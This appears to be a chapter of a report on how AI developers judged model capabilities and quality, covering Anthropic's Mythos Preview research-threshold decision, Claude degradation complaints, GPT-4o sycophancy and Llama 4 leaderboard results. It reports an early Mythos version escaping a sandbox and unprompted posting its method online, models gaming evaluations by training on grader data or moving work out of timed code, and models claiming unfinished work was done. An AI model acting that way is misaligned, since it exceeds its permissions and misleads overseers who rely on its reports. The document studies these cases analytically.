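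Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number of fixes. Developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and many open-source maintainers were so overloaded that some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that developers didn't announce. The independent checks suggest that the flaws exist, and they are stronger evidence than the low number of fixes. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because outsiders can't examine most of the flaws.

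Partners' reports also provide little information about attacks on defended networks. The partners were looking for flaws in their own software, often with access to its code, and had no reason to move through someone else's network unnoticed.

### How the two discoveries compare

Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos Preview within six weeks of staff first using it, and before any public release. It discovered the espionage campaign almost four months after releasing Opus 4, or about six weeks after releasing Opus 4.1 if the hackers used that model. The public learned about the campaign two months after its discovery. These delays can't be used to estimate how long a campaign can go unnoticed, since they come from a case that Anthropic detected.

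The difference in harm was greater. Before Anthropic stopped the campaign, the hackers had broken into several organisations and stolen data, including login details. The tests of Mythos Preview involved no known attack on an outside organisation, but they did carry risk. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

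Restricting the model also kept most defenders from using it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The restriction gave defenders extra time, which helps only if they use it to fix the flaws.

The test evidence was also easier to check. AISI repeated the same attack under known conditions and counted the successes, and academics developed further tests. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its descriptions of some flaws it was keeping secret. Once it releases the descriptions, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprints and that the company had them in April. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the 2025 campaign or measure how much of it depended on the hackers' skill.

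But the campaign, unlike the tests of Mythos Preview, provided evidence of success against real organisations that had not agreed to take part. It also showed how skilled people might combine an imperfect model with ordinary tools. Testers can apply this by building a similar scaffold, letting experts approve each stage and trying the model on many different networks. AISI plans to add active defenders and alarms to its simulated networks, which would make its tests more like the conditions the hackers faced.

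## Anthropic's AI research threshold: staff use decided after the tests ran out

While testing Mythos Preview's hacking skills, Anthropic also had to judge whether the model could speed up AI research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

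### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the model's system card, a model crosses the policy's AI research threshold if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

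Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which models help build better models, which then help even more. It wants the threshold to catch such a loop early. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so doubling the company's pace through hiring or buying more chips would not cross the threshold.

### How a rule-out test stops working

A rule-out test is a task that a model would probably have to master before it could do something dangerous. Failing the test is evidence that the model is safe, but passing doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Similarly, someone who can't swim 100 metres can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim 100 metres may or may not be able to cross it.

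Anthropic's tests were AI research tasks, and it equated certain scores on them with hours of expert work. The table compares those scores with the results for Mythos Preview and for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026.

| Task | Level and expert time | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 300 times as fast (40 hours) | 399 | 431 |
| Forecasting a time series | error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.55 | 4.51 |
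| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast (4–8 hours) | 61 | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot | score above 12 (4 hours) | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Writing a compiler | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 77.2% | 85.3% |

Only the compiler results were below the level Anthropic had set. Anthropic did not argue that this one failure ruled out the danger. That argument would have been weak because it assumes a model must be able to write a compiler to speed up AI research, when a model that passes 77% of the hardest compiler tests could still help researchers a great deal.

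Some of the high scores also needed checking. In the language-model task, Mythos Preview moved the work out of the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic discarded the runs that used such tricks.

While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found another fault in the language-model task. Runs had used different types of processor, so the measured speedups depended partly on the hardware. When Anthropic repeated the test on one type, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by 46%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, mostly because it tended to stop after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so its average understated what it could do.

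### What Anthropic relied on instead

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic says it based its decision mainly on this daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for applying the policy, reached this view by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this view is "inherently difficult" to show to outsiders.

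To illustrate the judgement, the company published examples of the model's mistakes. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four errors, some of them after asking for a fact-check. It also mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. In another session, it gave two confident, contradictory answers about how Anthropic's API worked. It sent a trial request only when the user asked, and that one request showed that the second answer was wrong.

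In the third example, the model was trying to make a program faster. It ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded an unusually fast 7.473 as a new best. A researcher who worked this way would report many improvements that did not exist.

Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model made such mistakes. Many look like failures of propensity, since the model could find the right answer when someone told it to check. But several employees had been working full-time on such problems for months, and Anthropic doubted that better elicitation would generally solve them. If the model still needs a person to catch its errors, it has not replaced that person, even if it knows enough to avoid making them.

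Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on its scaffold. Staff said its weaknesses included managing vague week-long tasks, checking its own work, and research "taste", or judgement about what is worth trying.

The survey was a kind of rule-out test. Replacing a junior employee is much easier than replacing the whole research staff, so a clear "no" to the easier question would have settled the harder one. The result was less clear, because four of the 18 respondents said yes. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 6% to 48% of the staff holding that view. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as they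 had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

### The evidence pointing the other way

In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. A geometric mean gives very large multiples less weight than an ordinary average does. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience.

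The other warning came from a measure of the overall trend. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model, using Epoch AI's method, which estimates test difficulty and model ability on the same scale. It then fitted two joined straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 20, the result would be 2.

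The actual result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic chose as the point where the line bends, so the range is not a margin of error. If the line bends at the last model before Mythos Preview, the slope after the bend depends on Mythos Preview alone. That model's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

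Despite these problems, the measure could have been reassuring, because AI could hardly have doubled the pace of progress if progress had not sped up at all. But progress appeared to have sped up, so Anthropic had to find out why.

### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from tracing the gains to advances made by people. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. Outsiders cannot check this otherwise good answer because the company keeps the advances secret, though it did give external reviewers some additional detail.

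It also argued that the trend reflected help from older models, so it could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to the next generation. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, says this reasoning seems backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. The objection is sound, but it matters only if AI caused the rise, which Anthropic denies.

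Employees had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, it found real contributions, but they were smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

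The remaining argument was that making researchers four times as productive does not make progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power to try out ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that progress sped up less than twofold, and that doubling the pace through productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

Redwood Research disputes that last figure, using a simple formula:

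speed of AI progress = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

Here *L* is how many times as fast the staff work, with the company's computing power unchanged. The exponent of 0.55 reflects how computing power limits research. The ⅔ is the share of AI progress that comes from research, and the rest comes from using more computing power to train models. If *L* is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent is uncertain. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and its formula gives quite different answers for them.

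| Exponent | Speed of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With the highest exponent, a true fourfold speedup would have taken Anthropic past the threshold. Anthropic's estimate of about 40 times would be right only if the exponent were about 0.25, although Redwood Research doesn't trust its formula for speedups above about 30 times. Anthropic may have good reasons for its estimate, but it did not publish the calculation.

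### What does "four times" mean?

Redwood Research's main complaint is that Anthropic never defined the productivity gain. A fourfold gain could mean that, to get as much done without AI, the company would need everyone to work four times as fast, or that it would need four times as many employees. Having four times as many employees is a smaller advantage because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided.

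A still weaker meaning is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Suppose a researcher needs one chart but asks Claude for ten because the extra nine take almost no effort. Making all ten by hand might take days, but without AI the researcher would have made only one. Comparing the time needed for the same work would greatly exaggerate what the model had added.

Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work about 1.55 times as fast. In Redwood's formula, that speeds up AI progress by only about 18%. METR's first trial gives some support to a figure lower than fourfold, since the developers in it believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In September, METR told Anthropic that it too suspected the fourfold figure was an overestimate.

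The criticism weakens Anthropic's argument but makes its conclusion more likely to be right. If the true gain was closer to 1.5 than to 4, Mythos Preview was well below the threshold, and the uncertain estimate of how productivity affects progress matters much less. Redwood Research still wants to know how the question was worded, how long people spent answering, and what the company's leaders believe. It would prefer that an outside group run such surveys.

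### How far to trust the judgement

In its February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. For Mythos Preview, the survey only supplemented the company's experience of daily use. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examines the February report, finds several features of the Opus 4.6 survey that could have made the model look less capable.

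The lowest probability that respondents could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see".

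Five participants initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct this. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

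METR also disagreed with the reasoning behind the survey, because a model that can't replace researchers might still accelerate progress dangerously. For example, progress might become much faster if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Mythos Preview had no such record, because the Glasswing partners could use it only for cybersecurity work.

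The people who judged Mythos Preview worked for Anthropic, which benefits from using and selling the model, and they reached the conclusion that required less of the company. According to METR, the February report accepted that Anthropic's risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if the company became less confident that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Even an honest employee may find it easier to accept a conclusion that lets work continue. METR's review was not fully independent either, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not and made no redactions.

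On the other hand, Anthropic's employees are unusually well placed to judge whether a model can replace them. They know how to get good work out of it, have plenty of computing power, and would gain a great deal if it could take over a research project. Their failure to hand over such projects is therefore much better evidence of the model's limits than the failures of casual users. The main weakness of this evidence is the short time they had, since people may need more than six weeks to learn how to organise their work around a new model.

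The high test scores were consistent with this judgement because they showed that Mythos Preview could do certain well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns the whole job or the overall speed of research. Nobody had shown a success at that level. Anthropic also published the evidence against its conclusion, which it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". The judgement was probably right, but outsiders have to take much of the case for it on trust.

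An outside test partly supported the view that the model was useful but limited. The tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, but it also had too little time to run many experiments.

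### The same method with later models

Anthropic used more systematic usage evidence for Mythos 5. It sampled 886 day-to-day uses instead of picking mistakes from complaints, and had Claude search the sample for errors that a competent employee would not make. The largest group of errors that Anthropic illustrated was guesses stated as facts, with 41 cases. In another 16 cases, the model said it had finished or checked work when it had not.

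The five groups that Anthropic illustrated contain 73 cases, about 8% of the sample. This count is more informative than a few striking examples, but without the same count for human engineers, it doesn't show how far the model was from replacing one. Claude may also have missed mistakes of a kind it tends to make.

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence against a feedback loop, because a loop should push each new model further above the trend. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information. Anthropic reached the same verdict for Opus 5, which followed in July.

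By August the company was less sure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products, and that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Like the number of charts in the earlier example, the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed, because people may use AI to write code they would not otherwise have written.

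By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it had replaced the old research tasks with CoBench, a new test built from its own records. The model receives a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares the answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

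CoBench brings back a rule-out test, using problems from actual work. However, it tests only whether a model can diagnose a known problem, which is a small part of research, and Anthropic chose the 85% level itself. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated more briefly, and gave more weight to its staff's impression than to the ranking.

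Mythos 5.1 stayed close to the trend of recent models, which Anthropic now describes as a single upward jump followed by progress at the old rate. This partly supports the company's judgement in April, but it admits that its indicators would be slow to show a recent acceleration, and it keeps many of them secret. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a general problem, with evidence about AI automating its own research coming almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

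### TasteVal: a harder test of research judgement

Both Anthropic's staff and METR named judgement as a weakness of these models. Judgement is hard to measure because experts often disagree about which research idea is better. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals and scored models on whether they preferred the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers did. This benchmark can show that a model agrees with experts, but not that the preferred experiments would have worked.

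In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured judgement by its results instead. They created eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the score. Each attempt could use one advanced AI chip for up to 40 hours.

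For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits. They could not use AI to design experiments, but they were paid to study the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human result as the standard.

A model's multiplier expresses its judgement as a saving in computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

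The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. The two findings are compatible because a model that reaches the expert's best score in 10 hours instead of 20 doubles its multiplier, even if its final score stays the same. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at finding good solutions.

TasteVal can't serve as a rule-out test for Opus 5.5, because the model did better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn treat better judgement as equivalent to more computing power for experiments, so a multiplier of 2.3 means the equivalent of 2.3 times as much. In Redwood Research's formula, that would make AI progress about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace through better judgement alone would take a multiplier of about 7.7. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, the best models would reach 7.7 about five months after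 Opus 5.5.

That projection assumes the eight tasks are typical of AI research, which is doubtful. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to verify, and told the models which problem to work on. METR, whose findings on Mythos 5.1 appear in Anthropic's system card, suspects that much real AI research has slower and more expensive feedback, so researchers have to predict what will work before they can test it. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on the tasks that required the most judgement.

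## User complaints about Claude and user ratings of GPT-4o

Anthropic's staff judged Mythos Preview by working with it every day. Customers also use AI models every day, and developers learn their opinions from complaints, ratings and votes. In 2025 and again in 2026, users correctly complained that Claude had got worse when Anthropic's tests showed no decline. But good user ratings helped persuade OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

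### Three faults in August 2025

Some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these reports apart from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate faults in the systems that run Claude.

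One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. These requests got poorer answers. At first, the fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, which unexpectedly sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of them.

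The other two faults came from changes in late August and affected how Claude selected tokens. Claude writes text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so the answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The remaining fault was in a compiler for Google's AI chips. It sometimes removed the most likely token from the options, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

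None of these faults changed Claude's weights. The same model would have answered as well as before on correctly configured servers, so users had detected a problem with the service rather than a loss of capability.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect that many people because each sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual errors were clustered, because the server that handled a request usually handled the follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had a whole session of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

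### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also admits to relying too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary a good deal by chance.

A rough calculation suggests the early fault would have been hard to find. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the expected score falls by only 0.56 points, while the typical random error on 500 questions is about 2 points. A tester would need about 27,000 answers for the drop to be twice the typical random error.

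If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the same assumptions give a drop of about 11 points, which a tester should notice. But many of those requests probably still got correct answers. If their success rate fell from 70% to 60%, the overall score would fall by only 1.6 points. To detect the fault, a benchmark also has to run on the servers customers use while the fault is happening. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on those systems.

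Users sent far more requests than any benchmark contains, and many could compare Claude's work with its work on the same project a week earlier, but they could not see what had caused the problems. Anthropic had records of its own changes, but when complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules that limit when engineers may read conversations also slowed the search for the cause.

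The reports remained useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. It first observed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on 4 September. It then noticed that users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 matched the same fault, and undid the change for that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

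Users complained again in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had found the medium setting slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the decline. Complaints continued after Anthropic made the setting more visible, although most people left it at medium, which could have looked like satisfaction. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

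On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude forgetful. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each change. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning.

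Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch this bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

The last change was to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After more complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

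A company that runs many tests will sometimes see a 3% drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models. But the instruction can't have caused the complaints that began in March.

Throughout the episode, a benchmark run on these models through the API would have measured their capability accurately, but not the performance Claude Code's users were getting. An analyst who judged the models' abilities from that month's Claude Code logs would have underestimated them, and should not have used the logs to argue for weaker safeguards.

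### How ratings helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o a year earlier shows how ratings can mislead. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

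Users' ratings influenced both how OpenAI trained the update and its decision to release it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Adding predicted user ratings as a training signal can make training favour flattery, even when the main signal has more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer to someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and ratings have a weight of 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68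 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours flattery. OpenAI believes something like this happened, though it does not blame the ratings alone. It thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it.

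OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode.

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it partly measured user approval, which training had rewarded. A model trained to win approval can get good ratings even if the training made its answers worse in other ways. A rating also records only how someone felt just after reading an answer. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages them to quit their job, then regret quitting months later. Even after finishing a task, people can misjudge how much AI helped, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought it had saved them time.

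Usage data also helped to correct the mistake. OpenAI watched early use, feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The testers described a vague feeling that no one could have reproduced. Their remarks still deserved more weight than a stranger's, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and had compared many versions. OpenAI could have tried to turn their unease into a test, for example by having the model respond to people with bad plans or false beliefs. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

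Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o in February 2026 led to protests, partly because users found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. The protests are good evidence that some users valued the model highly, but not that its advice was sound or that most users felt the same way.

### Llama 4 and the votes on LMArena

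Earlier in April 2025, a similar confusion between users' approval of a model and the model's ability had embarrassed Meta. LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people enter a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings. On this kind of scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the contests that don't end in a tie.

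When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in an announcement that Willison reproduces. The rating put this version in second place, but the version people could download was different. The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena objected that Meta should have made clear it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it typically gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

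When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the ordinary version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. Formatting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the versions.

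Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

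*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. Testing many versions and publishing the best score exaggerates a model's quality, even if no version is customised for the site. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. That rule prevents a company from advertising a version it never releases, but the winning score will still tend to be too high unless LMArena measures that version again with new votes.

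Developers can also train models to suit voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from LMArena raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar requests. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site, but the result comes from a controlled experiment and does not depend on their view of LMArena's policies.

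The votes accurately showed which answers people preferred, but they were wrongly treated as evidence of ability and applied to a version the voters had never seen.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Votes from the same website also provide the best evidence that people can become less satisfied with an unchanged model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only contests between fixed model versions, and voters didn't know which models they were judging.

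Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a minimum standard, *r*, and rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it:

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it. If the answers stay the same and *r* rises, voters will reject more of them.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Among the fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes, which should have changed if one of the two had deteriorated.

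The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Both findings suggest that better models had raised people's expectations. Chen and colleagues could not read the requests and relied on labels for language, difficulty and subject, so harder requests may still explain part of the trend. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

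Rising expectations can hide progress as well as create an impression of decline. By August 2024, a typical model on the site had an expected score of 78% against a typical model from May 2023. But 20.6% of all votes on the site were "both are bad", slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the trend in one model's results by subtracting the trend for other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could similarly keep an old version available on servers it knows are working properly and use it for comparison. If dissatisfaction rises by 6 points for the current model and 5 for the old one, subtracting the shared rise leaves only 1 point to explain.

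### Tracing complaints to a cause

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the release of a new model on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI's own use and main product statistics showed no decline. The complaints came from a mixture of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the Codex team found no single large fault that could explain them.

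The team did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex became less accurate when it summarised a long conversation repeatedly. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which may have worsened some people's results, since the team's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better.

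Some of the remaining complaints may have been justified, because the investigation missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user under the name johnzfitch, describes it. From 1 October, Codex removed certain settings that tell programs where to find software libraries on the user's computer. On some machines, the programs that Codex started then fell back on much slower methods. One test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

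On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch told OpenAI what caused the fault and sent a small example that reproduced it, along with measurements of its effect. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The fault slowed the tools Codex used, not the model itself, and it appeared two weeks after the complaints began, so it can't explain the earliest ones. Still, a week of full-time investigation had not found it. A failed search for a fault is weak evidence that users are imagining a decline, just as a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

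Most complaints are much harder to use. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, a user wrote that Codex took five minutes to give a vague answer to a question that rival products answered well in under 30 seconds. The cause could have been the missing settings, a busy server or a poor choice by the model. An engineer can't tell which from this description, but could investigate with the exact request, the Codex version and an earlier result for comparison.

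Specific symptoms help engineers find a fault because few causes can produce them. A Thai word in an English answer points to a fault in how the model chooses tokens, while "Claude seems lazy" could have many causes. A reproducible example also lets engineers check whether a fix works. Anthropic says that users who sent it such examples or posted them online made it possible to find the faults of spring 2026.

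Persistent complaints reflect more than a few bad days, but either a real fault or rising expectations can produce them. Timing can help tell these causes apart. Expectations on LMArena rose by a point or two a month, whereas complaints about Claude jumped on the day Anthropic changed its servers. But large companies change their software so often that some change will precede almost any jump in complaints. The evidence that a change caused the complaints becomes convincing when engineers undo the change and the symptom disappears.

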